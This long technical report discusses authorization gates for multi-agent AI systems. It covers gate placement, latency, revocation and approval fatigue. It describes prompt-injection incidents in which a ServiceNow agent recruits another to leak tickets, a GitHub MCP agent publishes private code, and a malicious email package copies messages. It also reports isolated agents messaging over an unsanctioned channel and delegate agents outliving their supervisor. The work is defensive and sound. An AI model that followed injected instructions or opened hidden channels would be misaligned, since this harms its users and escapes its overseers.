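The rules in SAGA and SEAgent use facts that a program can look up, such as the sender, the tool, the path or the number of requests so far. They can't determine whether a sentence claims an approval that nobody gave, or whether paying a supplier is relevant to summarising the inbox. A model can at least attempt these judgements, as the Observer did with forged approvals.

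The two also make different kinds of mistakes. A fixed rule treats the same request the same way every time. For example, SEAgent's wrongful refusals on API-Bank had a common cause that the researchers could identify. This consistency also helps an attacker, who can exploit a gap in the rules repeatedly until somebody closes it.

A model's mistakes are harder to predict. Safin and colleagues set their model to answer as consistently as possible, but the share of safe tasks it refused still varied widely between runs. They also cite Ando's work on a model that audits other agents and may approve an unsafe action because it matches the user's request.

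A model that guards a system can itself be manipulated by the text it reads. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, in which one model plans which tools a task needs and the system flags calls outside the plan. When hostile text from a database reached the planning model, 43 to 55 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 3 to 6 percent when it reached only the models that handle individual tools. IsolateGPT also wrongly flagged 18 percent of the API-Bank tasks that needed two tools, while SEAgent flagged none. Ji and colleagues developed SEAgent, a competing system, but the difference in attack success within IsolateGPT is still informative because it involves the same system and the same kinds of attack.

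If a model can only object to a request or send it to a person, fooling it therefore gets an attacker nothing that the fixed rules would have refused. The risk is greater when the model's approval can override those rules, because the attacker then gains whatever the model can approve.

The invoice company could have a model compare each of O's payment requests with the user's instruction. On a day when the user has asked only for a summary, the model should flag any payment. If an email misleads the model into approving one, the gate still limits the payment to 200 euros and to suppliers A and B. The forged invoice from A meets both limits, so the model is the only automatic check left unless the company also keeps purchase records that the gate can consult. None of these experiments measured how often a model would detect such a forgery.

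## Where to put the gate, and what it costs to run

A gate can check an invoice against purchase records only if it runs where it can read those records. Its location also determines which requests reach it and who could switch it off. An operator has five main options and can combine them.

| Placement | What it sees | Who could tamper with it | What can miss it | What stops if it fails | Who runs it |
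|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middleware inside the agent's process | Calls made through it, and the text the model has read | Any code that runs in the agent | Calls that other code in the process makes directly | That agent | The agent's developer |
| Sidecar | Messages that leave the agent | Whoever controls the machine | Work inside the agent's process; routes the sidecar doesn't cover | That agent's calls | The team that runs the servers |
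| Shared gateway | Messages from many agents, so it can keep joint totals | Its administrators | Local tools; direct connections that use another credential | The calls of every agent behind it | A central security or platform team |
| Check at the receiving agent or tool | The final request and the receiver's own records | The receiver's owner, or an attacker who has taken over the receiver | Any other entrance to the same system | That agent or tool | The receiver's owner |
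| Operating-system sandbox | Files, network addresses and programs in use | The machine's administrators | Misuse of resources that the sandbox permits | The program inside it | Whoever runs the machine |

### What each placement can enforce

Middleware is the best place to trace where a value came from, because everything the model reads passes through the same program. It is also the easiest gate to disable, since an email containing injected instructions might lead an agent that can run commands or edit files to rewrite it. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026), a proposed standard for signed permissions and receipts, therefore requires the gate to run in a separate process that the agent cannot access.

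Michalak compares several positions for the gate outside the agent. A proxy in front of particular MCP servers is the easiest to install, but it misses shell commands and calls the agent makes through other software. A service mesh, which routes traffic between a company's programs through sidecar proxies, covers any call from one program to another. A gateway at the network's exit covers the most, because firewall rules can force all outgoing traffic through it. If that gateway fails, all the agents' outside calls fail too.

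Any of these gates still has to decode the messages it carries. If agent P encrypts its connection to the bank and the gate cannot decrypt it, the gate can check the bank's address but not the recipient or the amount. AgentROA names each MCP permission by its server and tool, and lets implementers define the names for everything else. For every other protocol, someone would have to map messages to permission names before a gate could apply detailed rules.

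An agent also can't gain much by going around a gateway if only the gateway has the credentials. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source product from Tuskira that works this way. The gateway adds the real credential to a request after approving it, so the agent never holds the credential. Each agent identifies itself with a gateway key, and the operator should attach a permission profile to that key. Otherwise, the default lets the caller choose any profile, which weakens this protection.

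A check at the receiver is the hardest to avoid. Michalak suggests that a payment system should refuse any agent request that comes without a signed receipt from the gate. For the invoice company, the receiver is the most valuable place for a check, especially if the check can also read the purchase orders. But the company can add one only to a system it runs or one whose owner agrees.

A sandbox is the natural choice for local MCP servers, which can open files without sending any message through a gateway. However, Bühler and colleagues' AgentBound installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so code that runs during installation can still contact any address. AgentBound then looks up the numeric addresses of the permitted sites and allows only those. Calls to a site will fail if it moves to a new address during a long session, and the server may be able to reach an unrelated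 site that shares a permitted address.

Strict sandboxes can also break ordinary software. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* tested its own isolation system with four unmodified MCP servers, and all 780 calls worked. But the Git server could not start under a strict read-only setting, because it needed permission to write to a special file that discards its input.

### The cost of a decision

Comparing a request with a policy takes very little time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao timed AgentCap over 10,000 iterations and found that the median time was 66.9 microseconds to issue a token, 79.9 to verify one and 151.4 for a three-level delegation chain. A call that needs a new token therefore takes about 0.15 milliseconds to authorize. Checking for forbidden combinations took 0.6 microseconds and updating the trust score took 1.0.

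Other prototypes are similarly fast. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds per decision, including two encrypted database writes. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), an operation that explains a policy took 0.016 milliseconds on average. The paper warns that its timings don't show how much time authorization adds, because the systems it compares also differ in their responses and logs. Measuring that would require running the same system on the same work with the check on and off.

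Bühler and colleagues compared the same servers with and without AgentBound's sandbox. They ran four common operations 1,000 times each: reading an environment variable, reading a file, writing a file and fetching a web page. The sandbox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a MacBook Pro and 0.29 milliseconds on a Debian virtual machine.

Starting a server took noticeably longer. The table gives the difference between sandboxed and unsandboxed start-up, averaged over five runs.

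| Server | Added on macOS | Added on Debian |
|---|---|---|
| Test server that steals a login key | 203 ms | 433 ms |
| Google Maps | 158 ms | 319 ms |
| Weather | 89 ms | 236 ms |
| Time | 160 ms | 181 ms |
| WeChat | 321 ms | 276 ms |

These figures exclude downloading and installing the server, so a real start can take longer. If an operator starts a server once and makes 100 calls, the time the sandbox adds to start-up averages at most about 4 milliseconds per call.

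Starting a new server for every call would be much slower, although it would stop the server from keeping one call's data in memory until the next. *Cartograph* (2026) measured about 400 milliseconds to start a process and 250 milliseconds for the opening exchange of MCP messages. Its gateway program added only 5 milliseconds to this in a test of ten trials.

### Network hops and human approval

The time to evaluate a policy doesn't include the time a request takes to reach the gate. In *aiAuthZ*, for instance, the gateway runs on a different machine from the agent, but the 0.030 milliseconds covers only the decision. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) estimates how much time the connection adds.

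| What the figure covers | Delay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing and verifying an AgentCap token | 0.15 ms | Sum of two medians, without a network |
| Web connection to an MCP server on the same machine | 0.39 ms | Measured median of 100 calls |
| *Cartograph*'s gateway program | 5 ms | Ten trials on one machine |
| Authorization lookup in a cloud registry | 53 ms | Reported for a system that *aiAuthZ* uses as a comparison |
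| MCP through a remote proxy | 62 ms | Modelled median; 308 ms at the 99th percentile |

On these figures, sending a request through a remote proxy takes about 400 times as long as AgentCap's decision. The emailed payment passed through six hops, and sending each through such a proxy would have added about 370 milliseconds in total. Each hop would have a 1 percent chance of taking more than 308 milliseconds, so the chance of at least one of the six doing so would be about 6 percent, assuming the delays are independent.

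Users would probably tolerate this delay. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports that a language model typically takes 0.5 to 30 seconds to respond, and three agents would each need at least one response. The paper also cautions that its proxy timings come from a single machine. A production system would add trips to a policy service and a tool registry, and delays from other traffic.

Human approval takes far longer than any of this. If 5 percent of payments need approval and each approval takes ten minutes on average, that adds an average of 30 seconds per payment, about 200,000 times AgentCap's decision time. An operator who wants faster payments should therefore look at the approval rules before trying to speed up the policy engine.

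### Whole gateways and service meshes

*GatewayBench* (2026) tests complete MCP gateways, with a model choosing the tools. Calls through gateways that combine all the tools into a single flat list took about 0.6 seconds, however many irrelevant tools the researchers added. That time includes the tool's own work, so the gateway's delay is only part of it. But the time and the number of tokens (units of text that a model processes) for a whole task grew roughly in line with the number of tools.

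Hierarchical gateways let the model search for tools in stages, which kept task time and token use nearly flat. Strata averaged 0.2 seconds per call and Bifrost 0.1. A third, Enkrypt, took between 2.6 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-5.4 because its search functions returned long lists of servers and tools each time. How a gateway presents its tools can therefore affect speed much more than its policy check does.

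Sidecars have been used for longer in service meshes, where published figures for their overhead vary widely. *TraDE* (2024) cites a test of Istio, a widely used mesh, in which a pair of sidecars added 0.182 milliseconds of latency at the 90th percentile and 0.248 at the 99th, with 1,000 small requests sent per second. *Sidecars on the Central Lane* (2023) cites earlier research that found 30 to 185 percent more latency and 41 to 92 percent more processor use.

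Both can be true, because a fraction of a millisecond is a large percentage of a call that takes less than a millisecond. The total also depends on how many calls a request triggers and what the sidecar does with each. *Dissecting Service Mesh Overheads* (2022) modelled a large collection of applications and found that sidecars could add up to 100 milliseconds and 200 virtual processor cores for a quarter of them. The delay would be small compared with the seconds an agent waits for its model, but the extra processors might add noticeably to the company's costs.

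Running the check inside each program is faster. *Meshlib* (2026) reports lower latency with this approach than with the sidecar-based meshes Istio and Linkerd, or with Cilium, which handles traffic in the operating system's kernel. For agents, the gain in speed is too small to justify putting the only check on payments in a process that the agent might be able to change.

### When the gate is unavailable

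A gate that fails closed stops the agents whenever it goes down. A single gateway that is available 99.9 percent of the time will be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the company runs two and their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for less than three seconds a month. But if both read their policies from the same database, they will both fail whenever the database fails.

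In Michalak's design, a gate that can't reach the registry of agents' keys and revoked permissions can continue using stored information. It must mark each receipt it issues during this time as "degraded", and other systems may reject those receipts. Michalak also recommends an option to refuse all requests instead, especially in regulated industries. The invoice company could reasonably let R keep reading mail using stored information but refuse payments until the registry is back.

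Delays can have a similar effect to outages. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for a policy decision, because slow checks lead to retries and to access that bypasses the gateway. The modelled remote proxy would exceed that target on more than 5 percent of requests before any policy check began. If a developer gets tired of waiting and gives an agent its own credential, the agent can bypass the gate, so the gate's security depends partly on its reliability.

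### Hiding a tool and refusing its call

A gate can leave forbidden tools off the model's tool list, refuse calls to them, or do both. The results in *GatewayBench* suggest that a shorter list saves tokens. Leaving a tool off the list also makes the model less likely to request it, but the model can still guess the tool's name or find it in an injected email. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* therefore filters the list by the agent's role and checks permission again at every call. Pogorelec reports that Tuskira's gateway does the same.

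If the company can implement only one of the two, it should check calls rather than hide tools. Hiding can't enforce limits on arguments, since P needs to see the payment tool to pay anyone. An agent may also not realise that a hidden tool exists, and so can't tell the user which permission is missing. However, an attempt to call a hidden tool is useful evidence for investigators, because an agent that works only from its list of tools would never make one.

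### Keeping the rules up to date

Coarse rules need little maintenance. "P may use the payment tool" stays correct until P's job changes, while a list of approved suppliers must be updated for every new supplier. The extra work is worthwhile for payments, but not for every tool.

Vendors have not solved the problem of setting narrow permissions without blocking legitimate work either. It remains an open research question at Okta, an identity company that recently launched a gateway that checks agents' actions as they happen. Anthony (2026), in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*, reports that Okta plans to add decisions based on an agent's intent in 2027.

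Even short handwritten rules can go wrong. The sample policy in InfoQ's article has a rule that permits infrastructure changes only on weekdays between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC, according to the text. But the code reads the clock in New York, so it would refuse a change at 10:00 UTC and allow one at 20:00. Another rule blocks destructive plans by looking for a particular ending in the file's name, so a destructive plan with a different name would pass that rule. (A separate rule requires every plan to be registered.)

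Programs can write some of these rules. In 2021 Xing Li, Yan Chen and colleagues presented AutoArmor, which generates access rules for microservices, the small programs that together make up a large application. AutoArmor analyses each service's source code to find the calls it makes to the others, then permits those calls. When a developer changes a service, AutoArmor can update the rules.

This works because an ordinary microservice's code largely determines what it calls and why. The same is true of many MCP servers, which is why Bühler and colleagues could generate useful first drafts of manifests from code. An agent's code determines much less of this. O's code shows that O can send tasks to P, but whether O should request a payment today depends on what the user asked for. Generated rules can therefore cover which connections exist, but a person or a trusted business system has to specify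 the suppliers and spending limits.

Updating a policy can also interrupt work. AgentROA includes a hash of the current policy in each permission, and the gate rejects the permission as soon as the policy changes. Stricter rules therefore take effect immediately, but even correcting a spelling mistake means that every running agent covered by the policy needs a new permission.

### Approval fatigue

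When a gate asks for approval too often, people stop reading the requests. If someone in finance reviews 50 payment requests a day and one a month is fraudulent, then 12 of the 12,500 requests over 250 working days are fraudulent. Approving every request without reading it would be correct 99.9 percent of the time, and a mistake might go unnoticed for weeks.

AgentBound prompts for consent to permissions that change between runs, which is manageable for one developer but would be tiresome in a busy office. The invoice company could require approval only for new suppliers, changed bank accounts and payments above 200 euros, and display the unusual detail prominently.

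The approval process must also let the agent wait. InfoQ describes a gateway that returns a "pending" status with an instruction to retry once an outside system has issued a signed approval. The signature should cover the exact recipient and amount, so that the agent can't use it for another payment.

### Revocation during a long task

Suppose the operator withdraws O's permission to request payments halfway through a two-hour job. The gate can easily refuse new requests if it checks for revocation each time. But O may already have unused tokens, a payment may be waiting in a queue, and the bank may be processing another that the gate can't recall.

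Queued work is easy to overlook. In InfoQ's sample system, the gateway authorizes a request and puts it in a queue, and a separate program carries it out later. If the operator revokes the permission in between, the request still goes ahead unless the second program checks the permission again.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) presents a protocol that certifies, after the operator withdraws a source of authority, that no recorded token, delegation or work in progress can use it for any further protected action. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the system hasn't recorded, such as a credential that a developer copied into a script. An agent may also have the same permission from two sources. If the finance manager and the purchasing manager have both authorized P to pay supplier A, P can still pay after one authorization is withdrawn.

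Short-lived tokens limit how long a forgotten permission remains usable. With tokens that last 30 seconds, a two-hour task needs at most 240 renewals to stay authorized throughout. At AgentCap's median issuing time, these renewals would take 16 milliseconds in total. Through a remote proxy that takes 62 milliseconds per renewal, they would take about 15 seconds. The bigger drawback is that an outage of more than 30 seconds at the token issuer would stop the task.

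### Delegates that outlive their supervisor

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has given tasks to. If somebody shuts down O after it has asked R to search the mailbox and P to make a series of payments, R and P may keep running as separate programs, with nobody waiting for their results. Closing O's sandbox ends only the programs inside it.

Revoking O's AgentCap token also disables the tokens O has passed on, but shutting down O's process doesn't revoke the token, so the operator has to make shutdown trigger revocation. P's own tokens are a bigger problem, because revoking O's token doesn't disable them. To stop payments that O requested, P's gate has to record which task each payment belongs to and confirm that the task is still active.

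One solution is a lease, a permission that expires unless the supervisor regularly renews it. If O must renew P's lease every minute, P can start new payments for at most a minute after O disappears. P would also stop if O merely crashed or lost its connection, which could leave a batch of payments half finished. The company needs a record of completed payments so that a replacement for O can resume the batch without paying anyone twice.

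Some delegates should keep running after their supervisor stops. For example, a nightly backup can run after the agent that scheduled it has stopped. For such jobs, the operator can issue a separate permission with a named owner, a fixed end time and a limit on what the job may do.

### Agents under different owners

The company can set all these rules because it runs O, R and P. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes this case from two others. In a federated system, several organisations agree on common rules but none controls all the agents. In an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

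Suppose O asks supplier A's agent to confirm an order. The company can't change that agent's rules or revoke its credentials. A signed receipt from A's gate can prove that A's policy allowed the reply, but the company may not know what that policy permits, so it still has to check A's replies at its own gate. Under a federated agreement, the company could also require A to report revoked credentials within an hour and keep logs for investigations.

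A shared registry would make it easier to identify the other side. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending MCP with a registry of users, organisations, agents and tools across several systems. The participants would still have to agree on who runs the registry and what each permission means. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between separately run agents to future work. AgentROA has a field that permits or forbids delegation to another organisation, but it doesn't define the terms of such an agreement.

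Standards work on these questions is at an early stage. In January, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) explored how agents could use existing authentication and authorization standards instead of new protocols. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) submitted a draft on the same subject in March. It is an individual submission, which anyone can make, not an agreed standard.

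AgentROA was also an individual submission, and it expired in October 2026 without becoming a standard. Its published procedure has several gaps:

- It checks that a delegate's spending ceiling is no higher than the delegator's, but it never adds up what the agents have spent.
- It checks for human approval at two of the four authorization levels. Under a literal reading, a permission marked "dual control" could pass while its approval was still pending.
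- It treats a second use of the same permission in the same session as a replay and refuses it, although one permission is supposed to cover the whole session.

These look like drafting errors that a later version could correct. Michalak's company, Nivalto (2026), has filed a patent disclosure about the draft, so anyone who wants to build on it should check the licensing terms first.

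## Incident reports, official guidance and surveys

Security researchers have found the same weaknesses in products that companies already use. Three cases from 2025 are documented in enough detail to show whose authority each request used, whether the request stayed within the declared permissions, and which check would have refused it.

### One ServiceNow agent enlists another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit each other. AppOmni, a security company, describes a test in which Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research, created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. He put malicious instructions in one of that user's tickets. An administrator's agent processed the ticket and recruited a second agent, which copied a confidential ticket's contents to where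 the user could read them. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the test.

Both agents used the administrator's authority. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. ServiceNow also groups agents published to the same channel into one team and makes them discoverable to each other. Every action was therefore within the declared permissions. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email records outside the company.

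According to Costello, ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were working as intended and clarified its documentation. He told The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" (*ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked*, 2025).

A gate between the two agents could have blocked the request by intersecting their permissions, so that only actions allowed to both would go through. AppOmni describes the first agent as able to read and summarise tickets, so a request from it would not have carried permission to change one. Intersecting the second agent's permissions with the user's would not have blocked the request, because the user was an administrator.

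Costello recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams and requiring approval for tools that change records or send email. However, one ServiceNow setting, off by default, makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does.

AppOmni (2025) launched a product for monitoring these agents in the same month the finding made the news, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem. However, administrators can check their own systems for the defaults Costello lists.

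### Private code in a public repository

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs used demonstration repositories to show how an agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server could leak private code. Text that a stranger had posted in a public repository led the agent to read private repositories and publish what it found.

The agent used the account owner's authority, which covered both public and private repositories. It had permission for each read and for the final write, and only the combination was harmful. Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one server gave the agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

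A gate that checked only tool names would have had trouble here, because the same tools work on public and private repositories. It would also have needed to check which repository each call targeted. The user had asked only about one public repository, so a grant limited to that repository would have blocked the private reads. For developers who need several repositories, the gate could instead refuse public writes after any private read, but this would also block a developer who wanted to publish part of a private project.

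According to DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers said developers could also avoid the leak by checking each action before approving it, but suspected that many choose "always allow".

### An email tool that changed after adoption

The package `postmark-mcp` let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. It was available on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. According to Postmark, an impostor published it under the company's name, built trust over 15 versions, and then released version 1.0.16, which secretly copied every email to an outside address.

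ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports that the package was downloaded more than 1,643 times before its removal. Koi Security, which discovered the change, estimated that it may have exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. That estimate is based on download counts, and Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that the true number is unknown and may be smaller.

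The server used the email access that its users had given it. A gate between the agent and the server would have received an ordinary request with the right recipient, because the server added the extra one afterwards. A sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark would probably have allowed the hidden copy, because it went through Postmark as part of the same email. To catch the copy, a gate would have had to sit between the server and Postmark and compare the email's recipients with those the agent had requested.

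Pinning the exact version as well as the publisher's key would have kept the harmless code in use until somebody approved an upgrade. An operator who asked Postmark would have learned that the company had not published its MCP server on npm, and would have rejected every version. Looking up the developer might have been falsely reassuring, since he used his real name and had several legitimate projects, according to Expert Insights.

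Removing the package from npm also left the installed copies running. A gate could have stopped them if it had regularly checked a list of withdrawn versions.

The table compares how common checks would have handled the three cases.

| Check | Now Assist | GitHub | `postmark-mcp` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller's credential is valid | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| The server's version matches an approved one | Allows | Allows | Refuses 1.0.16 if only earlier versions have approval |
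| The request fits a grant limited to the user's task | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| The user approves each write or email | Refuses if the user notices | Refuses if the user notices | Allows, because the user sees no hidden recipient |
| The recipients leaving the server match the agent's request | Does not apply | Does not apply | Refuses |

No single check in the table stops all three cases. An operator limited to two checks might choose task-limited grants and exact version pinning, which together cover all three, but three cases are too few to show that this pair is best in general.

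### Attacks that nobody reports

Two of the three cases are demonstrations by researchers, and only `postmark-mcp` involved a real attacker. All three reports came from security companies, which have good reason to look for dramatic failures but little reason to write about attacks that a customer's gate blocked.

Incident reports can't be used to calculate how often gates work. Suppose one gate faces 1,000 attacks and refuses 990, while another faces 20 and refuses 10. Each lets ten attacks through, so the two could produce identical incident reports, although the first stops 99 percent of attacks and the second only half.

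Operators could supply the missing numbers from their gates' logs. Someone would first have to sort the refused requests, because each may be an attack, a model error or a gap in the policy. Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. For example, the log entry for an unwanted payment may look the same as one for a proper payment, since both carry the credential of an agent authorized to make payments.

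### Advice from six national cyber agencies

In May 2026, agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). (Two of the six agencies are American.) Several of their recommendations concern the work of a gate:

- Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, and refuse any agent or key that is missing from a trusted registry.
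- Make both sides authenticate on every call between agents, and between an agent and a service.
- Have a central decision point check each request, so that a permission granted at start-up does not remain in force unexamined.
- Restrict agents to approved tools and approved versions of those tools.
- Forbid agents to change their own privileges, and require an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants for any delegation that nobody approved beforehand.
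- Let designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, not the agent.

The agencies also suggest dividing work among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", which closely match the invoice company's O, R and P. Separate roles and strong identities would stop the emailed payment only if the operator also limited O's permissions to the current task, as the agencies advise.

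A fictional case in the guidance shows why the agencies want a check on every request. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, an example of what the agencies call a confused deputy. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

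The agencies recommend mutual TLS, a protocol in which both sides of a connection prove their identity, so that an agent cannot later deny having made a call. But mutual TLS doesn't leave a signed copy of each message for an outsider to check. A company that wanted to prove who ordered a payment would also need signed requests, which the agencies recommend separately.

They also propose having several agents approve actions of moderate risk. This adds little protection if all the agents use the same model and read the same hostile email, because whatever misleads one may mislead the others. Fixed limits on the amount and the recipient would be more dependable.

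The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out P's job if followed strictly. But the same guidance also describes how to approve high-stakes actions, through agreement among several agents followed by a human decision. The invoice company could follow the stricter advice by having P prepare payments and someone in finance send them.

All of this assumes that the gate covers every channel between agents, but the agencies warn that a compromised agent may use hidden ones. According to the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board in July 2026. The operator therefore has to check the approved channel and block other routes at the network level.

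The guidance contains no data on how well its recommended measures work. The agencies explain that current tests may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions, which they think makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Their advice is the considered judgement of experienced defenders, and most of it extends standard practices for other software. That is a good reason to follow it, but operators can't use it to estimate how many attacks each measure would prevent.

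The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* advises Australian businesses dealing with strangers' agents to assume that their own agent might be attacked and to limit what it can access inside the company.

### NIST's project on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still deciding what its project on AI agent identity should do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April, including on how to authorize agents and limit prompt injection. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

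NIST has since released a summary of the comments. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre that runs the project, still lists it as soliciting comments and leaves open whether a demonstration will follow. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".)

Two NIST staff members, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, have meanwhile drawn practical advice from the responses in NIST's *Back to the Future*. They warn against five habits:

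- lending an agent a person's own login;
- giving it keys that stay valid for a long time;
- granting it broad access;
- running it under a user's local account;
- asking people to approve too much.

Lending an agent a person's login is especially damaging to a gate, because the agent's requests then look the same as the person's. An ordinary API key doesn't prove which agent is calling either, since anyone who obtains the key can use it. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend that each agent have its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it.

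They also point to standards, some still in development, that could carry the information a gate needs. Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions than traditional tokens, so a permission could cover a payment of 180 euros to supplier A rather than payments in general. Transaction Tokens are meant to pass the context of an authorization along a chain of agents, narrowing it at each delegation. They could give P's gate the information that the user had asked O only for a summary. AuthZEN gives enforcement points a common way to query decision points from different vendors. The operator still has to write the supplier list and the spending limits.

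Fisher and Galluzzo compare approval fatigue to what happens when attackers send login prompts to a user's phone until the user accepts one. They mention approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one possible remedy. At the invoice company, someone could approve a list of the week's payments in one sitting. That would reduce the number of prompts, but it would help only if the gate then blocked any payment P requested that was not on the list.

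This advice is based on consultation and long experience with identity systems. NIST has not yet tested whether organisations that follow it suffer fewer harmful actions by agents.

### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released one for agents in December 2025. Three of the ten categories in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) are especially relevant to gates: misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identity and privilege, and insecure communication between agents.

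The third covers more than forged messages. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* describes it as a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation", meaning a check on whether a message's content makes sense for the task. In the ServiceNow case, the agents and their messages were genuine, so only a check on content or permissions could have helped.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name an example for six of them, but none for identity abuse or insecure messages between agents. The list reflects the opinions of more than 100 contributors rather than a count of attacks, so a category's place on it does not show how common the attack is.

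The categories are also a poor guide to choosing a check. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file the GitHub case under supply chain vulnerabilities, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as compromised tools, prompts, plugins or agents. That description fits `postmark-mcp` well, but GitHub's server was official and its code was not at fault. An operator who responded by verifying signatures and pinning versions would still have been exposed.

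OWASP has since moved closer to enforcement. In September 2026, OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard defines points in an agent platform where outside rules can intervene, so an operator can reuse the same rules across frameworks. This could spare developers from building a separate gate for each framework. The intervention points would still need protection from the agent, particularly if they run in the agent's own process.

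### How many organisations enforce limits

Neither the six agencies' guidance nor NIST's post gives a figure for how many organisations check their agents' requests. Fisher and Galluzzo call credential sharing common, but don't estimate how common. The studies of MCP servers by Huang and colleagues and by Padilla counted software rather than organisations, and one organisation may run dozens of servers or none.

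The responses to NIST can't fill this gap, because organisations chose whether to respond. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of filings to a separate NIST request, finds broad support for unique agent identities, limited permissions and fast revocation. Its examples include Okta, which sells identity services, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names and proposes a domain-based naming system for agents. Their agreement suggests that suppliers consider these measures practical, but it is much weaker evidence that customers use them or that the measures prevent attacks.

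A survey could easily produce a misleading number even with a good sample. Suppose it asked whether a company restricts what its agents can do. A company that used LangChain with no checks of its own could truthfully answer yes, because the framework limits the choice of tools, but its payments agent could still send any amount to anyone. A sponsor that sells gateways would also have an interest in questions that make the lack of checks look widespread. It would be more informative to ask what happens when an agent requests a payment to an unlisted recipient, and when the company's gate last refused a request.
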